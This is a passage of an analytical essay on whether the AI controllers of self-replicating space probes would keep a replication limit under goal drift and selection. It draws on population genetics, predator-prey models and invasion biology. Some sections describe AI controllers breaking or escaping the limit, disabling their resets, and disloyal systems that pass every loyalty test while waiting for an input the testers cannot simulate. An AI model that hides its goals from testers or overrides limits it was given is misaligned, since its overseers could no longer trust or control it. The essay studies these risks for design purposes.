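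The same update could have different effects on different probes. When Brown and Young retrained their agents to seek a second object, preferences from the first round persisted, including preferences for features that the second object lacked. If the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Controllers that had learned different things before an update might likewise have different priorities after it.

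### Storing a goal for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by AI systems of roughly human ability could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A written rule would not be enough, because it can't settle questions its writers never considered. They give the example of the Bible, whose writers we cannot ask about new technologies. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI system that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant. Error correction and copies in many places would keep it intact. When a hard question came up, the institution would start a fresh copy, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The copy would have no experience of earlier consultations that could have changed its values.

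This might suit a probe well, because a controller may need to decide about replication only once every few centuries and could leave the stored judge switched off in between. After a million years, though, the judge might have to learn so much to understand the question that the learning itself changed its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies of the judge separately, with the evidence in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. But on a probe, every briefing would draw on the same sensors and records, and probably on the working controller's account of them, so a bias in that account could mislead all the copies.

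The systems doing everyday work would still have to learn, so the institution would keep testing their loyalty. Testers would place a copy of a system in simulated crises where disloyalty could do great harm. As long as the testers were at least as capable as the copy, they should notice any clue it could use to recognize the simulation. They could also hold thousands of separate conversations with copies and inspect the system's internal computations for signs of dishonesty. Less experienced versions, which would have had less chance to drift, could question the more experienced ones.

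A disloyal system might behave well in every test and wait for a situation that the testers could not simulate. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a system that waits to see the factors of a very large number, which are easy to recognise but too hard for the testers to find. They also mention inputs that unfold over long periods, which would surely include a controller's centuries of real work at an unfamiliar star. In such cases they would rely on closely supervising the system and inspecting its computations.

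They conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. However, they have in mind an institution that dominates its civilisation and can tolerate inefficiency, whereas a lone probe would have to run its judges, testers and supervisors on hardware it had built itself. They also think that widely separated colonies could keep the original values if each expedition's values are stable, which is the point in dispute for probes.

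### Can designers separate the goal from the rest of the controller?

How much of this a probe would need depends on whether designers can keep its goals separate from everything else it learns. In an online exchange about the paper, a commenter suggested that if they can, values would stay fixed by default and probes would need no special institution. A co-author agreed that it would then be enough to store the file of values with plenty of redundancy and error correction, which would make the section on drifting goals mostly irrelevant. But the co-author had mostly been imagining systems without a clean separation. Humans seem to be like this, with values made up of many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought, so any new experience might shift them.

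Present language models have no such separation either, and the trading experiments suggest that storing the goal in a separate file would not be enough to create it. The agent's goal was a short text in its instructions. That text stayed the same throughout the pressure tests, but the agent's behaviour drifted because the text came to influence it less. Designers would therefore need to keep unchanged both the goal and the part of the controller that reads it and decides how much it matters. This may be easier for a replication limit than for most values, since counting copies takes less judgment than, say, deciding what makes people happy.

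### Escapes between replications

A controller that learns can change at any time, so an escape no longer has to wait for a replication. Let u be the escape rate per probe-year. If N probes run for T years, the expected number of escapes is uNT. A hundred billion probes running for a billion years would accumulate

10<sup>11</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>20</sup> probe-years.

To keep the expected number of escapes at 0.01, and so the chance of any escape at about 1 per cent, u must be 10<sup>−22</sup>. Each controller could then have at most one chance in ten trillion of escaping over its billion years. The earlier calculation for copying errors allowed the same chance for a single replication, which involves no learning.

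Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below u, testers need roughly 3/u probe-years without a failure, which here is 300 times the probe-years in the whole mission. A million simulated controllers, running a thousand times faster than real time for a thousand years, would supply 10<sup>12</sup> probe-years. Even if none of them failed, the true rate could be as high as 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> per probe-year, which would allow 300 million escapes over the mission. Any confidence in the figure would have to come from an argument about the design.

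Designers could make the target easier to meet by having every controller shut down permanently after a thousand years, with nothing to replace it. The total would then fall to 10<sup>14</sup> probe-years, and the permissible rate would rise to 10<sup>−16</sup>.

Regular resets to the original state could help even more if goals drift gradually. Suppose the value a controller places on the limit changes in many small random steps, with a 1 in 370 chance of drifting far enough within a thousand years for the controller to break the limit. Resetting every century gives the drift only a tenth as long to build up. If the drift follows a bell curve, the chance of an escape drops to about 2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> per century, or 2 × 10<sup>−23</sup> per year, which is low enough.

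A single observation might suddenly convince a controller that the replication limit no longer applied, and it could then build a successor before the next reset or disable the reset. Formation Research, a group that studies how AI could lock in bad values, proposes built-in restarts as a remedy but concedes that they would fail against a system that can modify its own architecture.

### What freezing the controller would cost

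A read-only controller such as Ellery's could neither learn nor redesign its successors, though it might still apply its goal in unexpected ways. It could take measurements and use any method its designers had foreseen, but it would be less competent because it could not get better at tasks they had not foreseen. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could not constantly reset all its systems and still act competently. They add that a civilisation that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

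The loss would be smaller if the designers knew a great deal at launch. They could train the controller on millions of simulated star systems before freezing it, which might leave little for it to learn on the way. Learning also doesn't always help. Every model that Han and colleagues put through five rounds of easy problems got worse at hard ones.

As a compromise, each controller could learn during its working life but give its offspring the original program, as Freitas proposed for the probe's stored instructions. Changes in the program could not build up over generations, but each new controller would have to relearn everything. Its parent could pass on some notes, and the studies of inherited drift and subliminal learning suggest which notes would be safest. A table of ore compositions for the offspring to consult would probably carry little besides facts. A full log of the parent's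 decisions could also carry its habits, and training the offspring on the parent's output might pass on preferences that no reader could find in the text.

Relearning would also take time. If a generation lasts 1,000 years and relearning takes 50 of those years, a lineage that passed on everything it had learned could finish each generation about 5 per cent sooner. A lineage that broke the rule against inherited learning would gain this advantage before its regard for the replication limit changed, and its goals could drift from then on.

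## How fast would a lineage that values limits less take over?

Under the argument's third premise, a difference in values matters only if it changes the number of copies. Suppose a controller that has reached its replication limit builds one more copy only if the benefit is larger than the weight it gives the limit. If the benefit is 5, two controllers that weigh the limit at 10 and 9 both stop, but if they weigh it at 5.1 and 4.9, the first stops and the second continues. A small difference in values can therefore affect copying when a much larger one does not, if the benefit lies between the two weights.

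The benefit of exceeding the limit would probably vary from star to star, since an extra copy is worth more where ore is plentiful or an earlier probe has gone missing. A controller that valued the limit slightly less would then exceed it slightly more often. Suppose each probe normally leaves two surviving copies and has one opportunity in its life to add a third. If one type of controller takes that opportunity 1 per cent of the time and another takes it 3 per cent, their average fitnesses are 2.01 and 2.03. The selection coefficient s, the proportional advantage in fitness per generation, is about 0.01. A type that always left four copies instead of two would have an s of 1.

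The kind of limit determines when the difference appears. A cap on copies per probe separates the two types as soon as the first controllers reach it. A cap of 30 generations has no effect for 29 generations and then stops the limit-keepers altogether. A cap on the whole population has no effect until the population reaches it, so potential limit-breakers replicate just like the others until then. If one in a million controllers is a potential limit-breaker, that proportion will stay the same as the population grows toward the cap, but a population of a hundred billion probes will include 100,000 of them. Their copying records would not distinguish them from the others, and they would all start to gain on the others at about the same time, once the population reached the cap.

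### Why most other differences in values would not matter

Controllers might disagree about many things besides the limit, but most of these disagreements would probably not affect how fast they replicate. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), suggests why, using the example of an AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. The assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power that are useful for almost any purpose.

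The same reasoning applies to two controllers, one of which wants to fill the Galaxy with telescopes and the other with gardens. Both would do well to build factories and probes before telescopes or gardens. Each could copy any method of growth the other discovered, so neither would have higher fitness and s would be zero.

Wei Dai, replying to the post, doubted that humans could copy every strategy, because some may be too subtle for them to understand. This matters less for probes, since controllers of the same design should be about equally capable. Wei Dai also objected that people who care less about the distant future will put less effort into shaping it, and this objection fits probes better. Christiano thought this would give AI systems a one-time advantage at most, while Wei Dai replied that humanity could lose much of what the future might hold even if the advantage occurred only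 once. Among probes, the advantage could recur. If the telescope-builder spent a tenth of its ore on telescopes in every generation instead of waiting, it would fall further behind each time, even though its goal had nothing to do with replication.

A limit that actually restrains replication violates the assumption more directly. A lineage that keeps the limit can imitate the mining, manufacturing and navigation of one that breaks it, but if the limit is ten copies, it cannot build an eleventh without breaking the limit too. Christiano mentions a similar case, in which people opt out of competition and leave a larger share of future influence to AI systems with other goals.

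A controller might conclude that the best way to serve the limit in the long run is to exceed it for now, so that probes that ignore it don't outnumber those that respect it. Selection would then act on it as on any other limit-breaker. Its descendants would have to return to the limit later, and any that delayed would leave more copies than the rest. The alternative is for limit-keepers to stop limit-breakers by force.

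### How long a takeover would take

Let x be the ratio of limit-breakers to limit-keepers. If s stays constant, this ratio multiplies by 1 + s in each generation:

x<sub>t</sub> = x<sub>0</sub>(1 + s)<sup>t</sup>, so t = ln(x<sub>t</sub>/x<sub>0</sub>) / ln(1 + s).

If x is the ratio of limit-breakers to other probes, the limit-breakers' share of the population is x/(1 + x). Biologists use almost the same formula for the spread of favoured genes. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* multiplies the ratio by e<sup>st</sup>, which gives nearly the same answer unless s is large.

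The table starts with one limit-breaker per million probes.

| s | Share after 24 generations | Share after 5,000 generations | Generations needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.02 in a million | 0.015% | 13,800 |
| 0.01 | 1.27 in a million | nearly all | 1,400 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 in a million | nearly all | 145 |
| 1 | 94% | nearly all | 20 |

With an s of 0.01, the ratio rises only 1.27-fold in 24 generations, and the limit-breakers need about 1,400 generations to become half the population. They make up less than 1 per cent of it for more than 900 of those generations, so anyone taking a census during that time could easily conclude that the limit was working.

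Actual times would vary around these figures. *Evolutionary rescue in resistance to pesticides* puts the standard deviation of the time a resistance gene takes to spread at roughly 1/s generations. If s is 0.01, that would be about 100 generations, which is small compared with 1,400.

Limit-breakers take over fastest when limit-keepers have already stopped growing in number. Suppose the limit-keepers have reached a cap of a million probes and now only replace their losses. A single limit-breaker whose lineage doubles in each generation will have 1,048,576 descendants after 20 generations, which is more than all the limit-keepers combined. If there were a billion limit-keepers instead, this would take only ten more generations, or 10,000 years if a generation lasts 1,000 years, as in Freitas's design.

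A lineage can also gain by copying sooner instead of more often. For example, a controller that inherits its parent's knowledge could skip 50 years of relearning in a 1,000-year generation. *Fixation probability of a beneficial mutation conferring decreased generation time* covers such variants. If every probe leaves two surviving copies, a lineage with a 950-year generation gains about 3.7 per cent on the others every 1,000 years. It would go from one in a million probes to half of them in roughly 380,000 years. But this works only while the population is growing. If each probe leaves exactly one surviving successor, a lineage that produces its successors sooner doesn't get larger.

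### Why the Galaxy might take 24 generations or 5,000

These figures make the number of generations very important. Ellery's estimate of 24 comes from a formula in the 2022 paper on interstellar probes:

N = Σ(1 + r)<sup>i</sup>, summed from i = 1 to m,

where r is the number of offspring each probe builds per generation and m is the number of generations. With two offspring per generation, N passes 424 billion after 24 generations, enough for every star in the Galaxy. The probes survive and keep building, so the first one eventually makes 48 copies. (The sum counts surviving probes again in each generation. The number in existence at the end would be 3<sup>24</sup>, or about 282 billion, which is still plenty.)

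The formula doesn't include distance, so it works only if every probe can always find room for two more, however many there already are. Ellery also assumes that a probe takes a few years to build its copies and that each copy then travels for about 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, covering 10 light years. After 24 generations, no probe could be more than 240 light years from home. At the density Ellery gives, 0.004 stars per cubic light year, a sphere of that radius contains about 230,000 stars. The tripling population would outnumber the stars it could have reached as early as the ninth generation.

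After that, growth depends on how fast the outer edge of the settled region moves. Crossing 50,000 light years, roughly the distance from the centre of the Galaxy to its rim, takes 5,000 flights of 10 light years, each followed by at least one replication. A probe that arrived at the rim would therefore have about 5,000 generations of ancestors, even though 24 generations are enough to build the number of probes needed.

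The two counts would agree if the probes flew much further before copying themselves. Ellery's million years for settling the Galaxy is the time needed to cross its diameter of 100,000 light years at a tenth of the speed of light. To fit only 24 generations into that time, each would have to last about 42,000 years and cover about 4,200 light years, passing millions of usable stars. Designers who worried about selection might accept this, since small advantages would have few generations to compound. But probes that stopped earlier to copy themselves would fit in more generations, so the long flight would itself be a limit that controllers had to respect.

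A third estimate of the number of generations comes from Sagan and Newman's warning about runaway probes. Ellery summarised it in 2025 as 150 generations over about a million years, ending with some 10<sup>47</sup> probes. To go from one in a million to half of the population, limit-breakers would need an s of about 0.78 over 24 generations, 0.1 over 150, or less than 0.003 over 5,000.

In the 2022 paper, Ellery argues that probes are unlikely to evolve into predators and prey because they need so few generations to fill the Galaxy. This argument holds if filling the Galaxy takes 24 generations, but it is much weaker if it takes 5,000. Generations also continue after every star has a probe. If probes wear out and build replacements every 1,000 years, 1,400 generations take only 1.4 million years, a small part of the Galaxy's remaining life.

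### Why most new variants die out by chance

The takeover times assume that limit-breakers are numerous enough for their average fitness to determine what happens. A new type starts with a single controller, whose probe might hit a rock or find no usable ore before it has copied itself. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth 2022) describes how the statistician R. A. Fisher worked out the consequences for genes. Fisher considered a large population of steady size, in which the average individual leaves one successor and a carrier of the favoured gene leaves 1 + s on average. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen when each is unlikely. With an advantage of 10 per cent (s = 0.1), a new variant has a chance of e<sup>−1.1</sup>, or 33 per cent, of leaving no successor and disappearing in the first generation.

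The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane later found the chance that a variant lasts indefinitely. Call this chance Q. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its founder's offspring die out, which for Poisson numbers gives

1 − Q = e<sup>−(1+s)Q</sup>.

When s is small, the solution is approximately Q = 2s. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of surviving, and as Charlesworth notes, even one with a 10 per cent advantage dies out about 80 per cent of the time. A much stronger variant, with an s of 1, has an 80 per cent chance of surviving under the full equation.

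Most lineages that die out do so early, but one with only a small advantage remains at risk for a long time. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) derives an upper limit on the chance that a variant is still present after a given number of generations. With an advantage (s) of 0.01, fewer than 9 per cent of new lineages remain after 24 generations. After about 240 generations, a surviving lineage has a more than 90 per cent chance of never dying out.

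Lineages that survive are larger than the simple formula suggests. Lineages with a 1 per cent advantage grow by an average of 1 per cent per generation when those that die out are included. If only 2 per cent survive, the survivors must eventually be about 50 times as large as that average. A surviving lineage therefore takes roughly 1,000 generations, rather than about 1,400, to grow from one in a million probes to half the population.

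Chance loss reduces the number of escapes that last. With an s of 0.01, about 50 controllers must independently become limit-breakers before one lineage is likely to last. If the escape rate is m per replication, lasting escapes occur at a rate of only 2sm. In a steady population with an escape rate of 10<sup>−11</sup>, 10<sup>11</sup> replications would produce one escape on average, but would have only about a 2 per cent chance of producing a lasting lineage with a 1 per cent advantage. Charlesworth points out that separate populations under the same selection pressure may adapt through different mutations, because chance determines which ones survive. Probes in different parts of the Galaxy might likewise break the limit for different reasons.

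Two of Fisher's assumptions may be wrong for probes. One is that offspring numbers vary as much as a Poisson distribution implies. *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models* gives a new variant's chance of survival more generally as 2s/ρ², where s is its reproductive advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring. If nine probes in ten left exactly one successor and the rest left either none or two, the variance would be about 0.1, and a variant with a 1 per cent advantage would have a nearly 20 per cent chance of surviving, up from 2 per cent. A new limit-breaking lineage would therefore be more likely to survive if probes were reliable, and less likely if most failed and a few left dozens of copies.

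The other doubtful assumption is that the population is steady. While probes are still spreading, every lineage tends to grow. If the average probe leaves two surviving copies, Haldane's equation gives a new lineage an 80 per cent chance of survival even with no advantage. A lineage with a slight tendency to exceed the limit would usually survive if it arose during the expansion, but would usually die out if it arose when the Galaxy was already full.

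A limit-breaker's copying would also enlarge the population. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* examines genes that enlarge the whole population as they spread. Unless the increase is enormous from the start, a gene with a small advantage still has about a 37 per cent chance of disappearing in the first generation, so its chance of lasting cannot exceed about 63 per cent.

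### Two simulations of mutant probes

Two published studies model mutant probes competing with their ancestors. Both treat the mutants as predators that take other probes apart for materials, and examine whether such predation could explain why we see no probes. Their models are versions of the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, placed 500 stars in the part of the Galaxy thought most suitable for life and joined them in a network along which probes could travel. At each star, the number of ordinary probes or "prey", R, and the number of predators, P, change as follows:

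dR/dt = b<sub>R</sub>R(1 − R/K) − d<sub>R</sub>RP − O<sub>R</sub> + I<sub>R</sub>

dP/dt = b<sub>P</sub>PR − d<sub>P</sub>P − O<sub>P</sub> + I<sub>P</sub>

Prey multiply at rate b<sub>R</sub> until they approach K, the number the star can support, and predators eat them at rate d<sub>R</sub>. Predators multiply by eating prey, at rate b<sub>P</sub>, and die at rate d<sub>P</sub>. O is the flow of probes to neighbouring stars, and I is the flow from them. In the main run, b<sub>R</sub> was 0.6, d<sub>R</sub> was 1.33, b<sub>P</sub> and d<sub>P</sub> were both 1, and K was 20, with probes counted in thousands and time in millions of years.

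The prey and predator populations rose and fell about every nine million years, and the swings shrank until both were steady. Without the small flows between stars, the equations balance at about 1,000 prey and 430 predators per star. Each star could have supported 20,000 prey, so predation has a large effect, but Forgan concluded that far too many probes remain for predation to explain why we see none. When he cut the flow between stars to a millionth of its original value, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle but reached similar totals. When prey grew at different rates around different stars, the swings never died away.

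Predators could not have replaced the prey in this model, because their only source of growth, b<sub>P</sub>PR, falls to zero when the prey are gone. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, objected that a fox cannot live on grass but a mutant probe could presumably still mine asteroids. They left out the network of stars and gave the mutants a second source of growth:

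dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

Here x is the number of original probes and y the number of mutants. The original probes multiply at rate α and turn into mutants at rate B. The coefficient β measures how quickly mutants eat the originals, and δ measures how much the mutants gain from doing so. Mutants also use ordinary raw materials to multiply at rate A, and they die at rate γ. Chen and colleagues set α at 1, β at 0.5, γ at 0.2, δ at 0.1, B at 0.01 and A at 0.95, in arbitrary units, and started with 300 of each type.

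The original probes quickly died out, and the mutants grew exponentially. The originals can increase only while βy is less than α − B, which with these figures means while y is below 1.98. The mutants grow at a rate of at least A − γ, or 0.75, even if they catch no other probes, so y eventually exceeds that level. Chen and colleagues got the same outcome when B was zero, which represents a mutation that happens only once. When A was zero, so that the mutants could live only on other probes, the two types coexisted, either in cycles or at steady levels.

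Based on this result, Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a probe's ability to recognise its own kind separate from its ability to gather materials, even though an engineer might want a probe to stop gathering if it could no longer recognise its own kind. They warn that linking the two functions makes it more likely that one mutation will damage both and produce predators that feed only on the original probes, which would stop the total number from growing. If the functions are separate, they expect any predators that appear to outcompete the originals and continue the exponential growth. This advice makes sense if the aim is as many probes as possible, but a designer who wanted a replication limit would be trying to prevent that growth.

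In 2025, Ellery responded to the predator-prey idea by arguing that the two populations would oscillate instead of dying out. Populations do oscillate this way in the simplest Lotka-Volterra model, where the predators depend entirely on their prey. But this argument doesn't answer Chen and colleagues, whose mutants don't need prey.

### If limit-breakers only compete for stars

A limit-breaker might build an extra probe and send it to an empty star without attacking anything. In the equations of Chen and colleagues, this means setting β and δ to zero. The original probes then grow at α − B, or 0.99, while the mutants grow on their own at only 0.75. New mutations keep the mutants from disappearing, but their share of the population levels off at about 4 per cent, so with these figures they could replace the originals only by eating them.

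If the original probes stop at their replication limit, however, their growth rate falls to zero while the mutants still grow at 0.75, so the mutants will outnumber them without eating any. In this model, peaceful mutants that break the limit win if they grow faster than the limit allows the original probes to grow, even if the mutants are worse at copying themselves.

The limit-keepers' fate afterwards depends on which probes they count towards the cap. If they count only their own, with a cap of a million, and replace any that fail, a million will remain. In a Galaxy with room for a hundred billion probes, they would end up as one in 100,000. If they instead count every probe they can detect, they will stop replacing their losses once limit-breakers push the total over the cap, and will gradually die out even if no limit-breaker attacks them.

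The pace also depends on whether unoccupied stars are available. One limit-breaker could have a million descendants after 20 generations only if enough of these stars were within reach. If each descendant needed its own star and each flight were 10 light years long, the lineage would have to spread through a sphere about 390 light years in radius, which would take at least 39 generations.

If probes already occupied every star and kept newcomers out, a limit-breaker could expand only when a star fell vacant. Suppose 1 per cent of stars become vacant every 1,000 years and a limit-breaker is twice as likely as a limit-keeper to fill any vacancy, because it sends twice as many probes. While limit-breakers are rare, their numbers would grow by about 1 per cent every 1,000 years. They would need about 1.5 million years to grow from one in a million probes to half the population, compared with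 20,000 years if they could double every 1,000 years while the number of limit-keepers stayed constant.

Ellery argues in the 2025 paper that a star system contains far more material than a probe needs to copy itself, so the number of probes it can support has no practical effect on how fast they replicate. If so, a limit-breaker could settle in a system that limit-keepers already occupied and build its copies from the asteroids they had left alone. It would find the most unused material where the limit-keepers' limit was strictest.

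## Does expansion into empty space favour lineages that replicate more?

Extra copies help a lineage only if they find somewhere to settle. While probes are still spreading through the Galaxy, empty stars are easiest to find at the frontier, the moving outer edge of the region they have reached. Lineages that stay at the frontier start most of the new colonies. They also end up with most of the territory, because most of the volume of a growing sphere lies near its surface. In the best-known model of this competition, the fastest lineages win, rather than those that copy themselves most.

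### Hanson's race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked how interstellar colonists would behave after a very long expansion, and whether such a wave could have passed Earth without leaving obvious signs. In his model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and grows a colony there, which later launches more seeds. A self-replicating probe is one kind of seed. Hanson assumes that the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it, because he doubts that anyone could enforce property rights over empty stars when rival claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. All colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving. Their values differ, or can change, and each colony can act on its own.

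A colony has to decide how long to grow before it launches and how far to send its seeds. After s years it has resources R(s), once it has paid for a launching facility, and if each seed costs C it can launch R(s)/C of them. Some seeds fail or hit dust on the way. Hanson writes A(x) for the number that must set out for one, on average, to survive a flight of x light years. As long as empty stars are easy to find, each colony therefore leaves an average of

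G = R(s) / (C × A(x))

successors. A generation lasts T = s + x/v years, where v is the speed of flight, so the lineage advances at an average speed of x/T.

Suppose that colonies at the frontier leave more than one successor each, so that G is greater than 1. They then have growth to spare. A colony could launch slightly sooner, or aim slightly further, and still leave at least one successor on average. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier, and the same reasoning would then apply to them. The frontier is stable only when nobody can go faster without dying out:

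maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

At the solution, G normally equals 1, which means that on average only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony, however many it launches.

A made-up example shows how far this can be from making the most copies. Suppose probes fly at a tenth of the speed of light, half of the surviving probes fail every 5 light years, and a factory can launch (s/50)² probes after s years. The table gives the distance at which an average of one probe is still working.

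| Years before launch | Probes launched | Length of flight (light years) | Years per generation | Average speed (% of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 2 | 5 | 121 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 10 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 141 | 8 | 15 | 291 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 16 | 20 | 400 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 64 | 30 | 700 | 4.3 |

The lineage that launches eight probes wins. A lineage that stays at each star long enough to build 64 falls steadily behind.

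A frontier lineage needs fewer copies if its probes are tougher. If the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces A to its square root. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain seeds do as well as a million that are twice as penetrating, or a thousand that are twice as penetrating again. A frontier lineage might therefore gain by using its ore to build fewer, better probes.

### Which limits would slow a lineage down?

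In the example, a cap of ten copies per probe would not slow a frontier lineage, because the fastest strategy needs only about eight. A cap of four would reduce the lineage's average speed by about 3 per cent, and a cap of two by about 20 per cent. Selection at the frontier acts against a cap only if the cap is lower than the number of copies the fastest strategy needs.

Behind the frontier, many stars are already occupied. If only one in four seeds that land reaches an empty star, a colony needs an average of four surviving seeds to leave one successor. Hanson finds that colonies further behind the frontier stay longer at each star and, if seeds are equally tough, launch more seeds. A cap of ten that made no difference at the frontier could hold a lineage back here.

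A cap on generations would have a much larger effect. If each flight covered 15 light years, a cap of 30 generations would stop every limit-keeping lineage 450 light years from home. All probes beyond that distance would belong to limit-breaking lineages, however rare those lineages were at the start.

A cap of one probe per star would hardly affect the frontier, where the stars have no probes yet. A cap on the whole population would be hard to obey, even for a willing controller, because it could not know the current total. If the settled region were 100,000 light years across, reports from the far side would be at least 100,000 years old.

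### Could anyone stop the race?

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson considered what it would take to prevent the race. A strong central government might give all colonists nearly the same personality and keep it that way for a million years. Colonisation would then be slow if every colonist wanted it to be.

Hanson thinks the crucial period begins when competing groups first become able to colonise other stars. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once its growth and technology level off, a colonist with a head start is very hard to catch. After enough colonists with varied personalities have escaped, threats and rewards from home no longer affect the frontier.

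After that, Hanson says, selection can shape the frontier if personalities vary enough and stay stable over enough generations. Accurate copying would provide the stability but remove the variation, unless controllers rewrote their own priorities. Hanson adds that one or two colonists determined to win at any cost might suffice, given enough generations. He cautiously estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that the whole scenario would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

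Variation could also come from probes launched by different civilisations. Buhler, in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, distinguishes selection within a civilisation from selection between civilisations. Selection within a civilisation favours members whose values lead them to expand most, and it stops if the civilisation locks in its values early. Selection between civilisations doesn't require any change in values. If one species launches probes with a strict replication limit and another launches them with none, the second may take more territory even if every probe copies its program perfectly.

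Buhler nevertheless expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger of the two if lock-in fails, because it has more opportunity to act. One commenter on the post thought even this selection would be fairly weak, since strong selection requires many different agents to compete for a long time. Another thought the answer depended on propulsion, because if moderately expansionist civilisations can already travel at close to the speed of light, more eager ones can't go much faster.

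### What spreading plants, beetles and toads evolved

Biologists have observed similar races among living things. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes how traits that help individuals travel accumulate at the leading edge of a spreading population, a process called spatial sorting. The fastest travellers reach the edge, breed with one another because no others are there, and pass on their speed.

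The best-known case is the cane toad, released in north-eastern Australia in 1935. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, it spread at 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the first decades and now spreads at 55 to 60. Toads in the long-settled area move less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front move more than 200. Offspring raised in the laboratory inherit the difference, so it isn't just a response to open country.

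Cane toads that disperse faster do not seem to reproduce more. Kelehear and Shine (2020), in *Tradeoffs between dispersal and reproduction at an invasion front of cane toads*, dissected more than 1,200 toads from one site over the three years after the invasion front arrived. Toads with longer legs and narrower heads, which suit them to travel, had smaller reproductive organs for their size. As the front moved on, toads that travelled less and invested more in reproduction increasingly dominated the population.

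Researchers can rerun an invasion without evolution in the laboratory, but not in the field. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017) let flour beetles spread through 60 rows of connected boxes of flour. In some rows, the beetles bred wherever they had travelled. In the others, the researchers shuffled the beetles among the boxes every generation, keeping the number in each box the same, so that fast beetles could not collect at the front.

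After eight generations, the unshuffled populations had spread about 6 per cent faster than the shuffled ones. When the researchers tested the offspring in uncrowded conditions, those from the front dispersed 92 per cent more than those from the rear, but the front's growth rate was 9.9 per cent lower than that of the shuffled populations. The unshuffled populations could still advance faster because the speed of a spreading population is about 2√(rD), where r is its growth rate and D measures how widely individuals disperse. A 10 per cent fall in r slows the front by only about 5 per cent, and the increase in D more than made up for it.

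Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, ran a similar test with bean beetles in rows of dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. After ten generations, the nine unshuffled populations had spread 8.9 per cent further on average than the nine shuffled ones. The unshuffled beetles had also evolved to disperse further, but their females did not lay more successful eggs than females from the shuffled populations.

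Unlike probes, the beetles mate. This difference is important because a probe copies itself alone, so its traits stay together. The closest match is thale cress, a small plant that almost always fertilises itself. Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, sowed equal amounts of 14 strains in the first of a row of pots and let them spread for six generations. For comparison, they replaced the seedlings in other rows with the same number of random plants from the original mixture, so that no strain could gain on the rest.

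When the pots touched, the evolving populations spread 11 per cent further than the non-evolving ones, a difference that could easily have been chance (P = 0.060). When the gaps between pots were 12 times the average distance a seed travels, the evolving populations spread three times as far. Taller plants that dispersed further did better where the gaps were wider. Williams and colleagues also think that success in crowded pots mattered more across wide gaps, because a population may have to build up before any of its seeds gets across. In that case, strains that produce more seed in a crowd spread faster.

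Stars are much more like separated pots than touching ones, so these results suggest that making more copies could help at an interstellar frontier. However, they don't show how much of the threefold difference came from extra seed and how much from better dispersal. All three experiments began with plenty of inherited variation, so selection could act immediately. In a population of probes built to one design, selection could not start until a variant appeared.

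### Chance among a few founders

Evolution made the beetles spread faster but less predictably. In Ochocki and Miller's experiment, final distances varied 41 times as much among the unshuffled populations as among the shuffled ones. Most unshuffled populations spread farther than the shuffled ones, but the two slowest populations were also unshuffled. In some populations the beetles had evolved to disperse less.

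Ochocki and Miller suspect a process called gene surfing. One or two beetles often founded the population of a new dish, so the genes they happened to carry became the genes of the front, and the same thing happened at the next dish. A harmful gene can spread this way if its carrier happens to arrive first, and Weiss-Lehman and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the slower growth of their front-line beetles.

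Founding groups would be smaller still at a probe frontier, where a single probe may found each colony. A standard approximation in population genetics shows when luck outweighs selection. If n probes carry on a stretch of the frontier in each generation, and one of them has a selective advantage s, the chance that its descendants eventually take over that stretch is

(1 − e<sup>−2s</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−2ns</sup>).

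With ten probes and no advantage, each probe's lineage has a 10 per cent chance of winning. A 1 per cent advantage raises that chance only to 11 per cent, and a 1 per cent disadvantage lowers it only to 9 per cent. A slightly slower lineage could therefore easily win, whether it kept the limit or broke it. Selection has a much stronger effect with a thousand probes, where a 1 per cent advantage raises the chance from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

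The thale cress populations spread more predictably when they could evolve, the reverse of what happened with the beetles. Ochocki and Miller suggest that the difference comes from how the organisms reproduce. When organisms mate, each front can end up with its own chance combination of genes, but among strains that copy themselves whole, the fastest tends to win every time. Probes also copy themselves whole, so the plants are probably the better guide. However, Williams and colleagues still found that in landscapes without gaps, strains that got ahead by luck tended to stay ahead.

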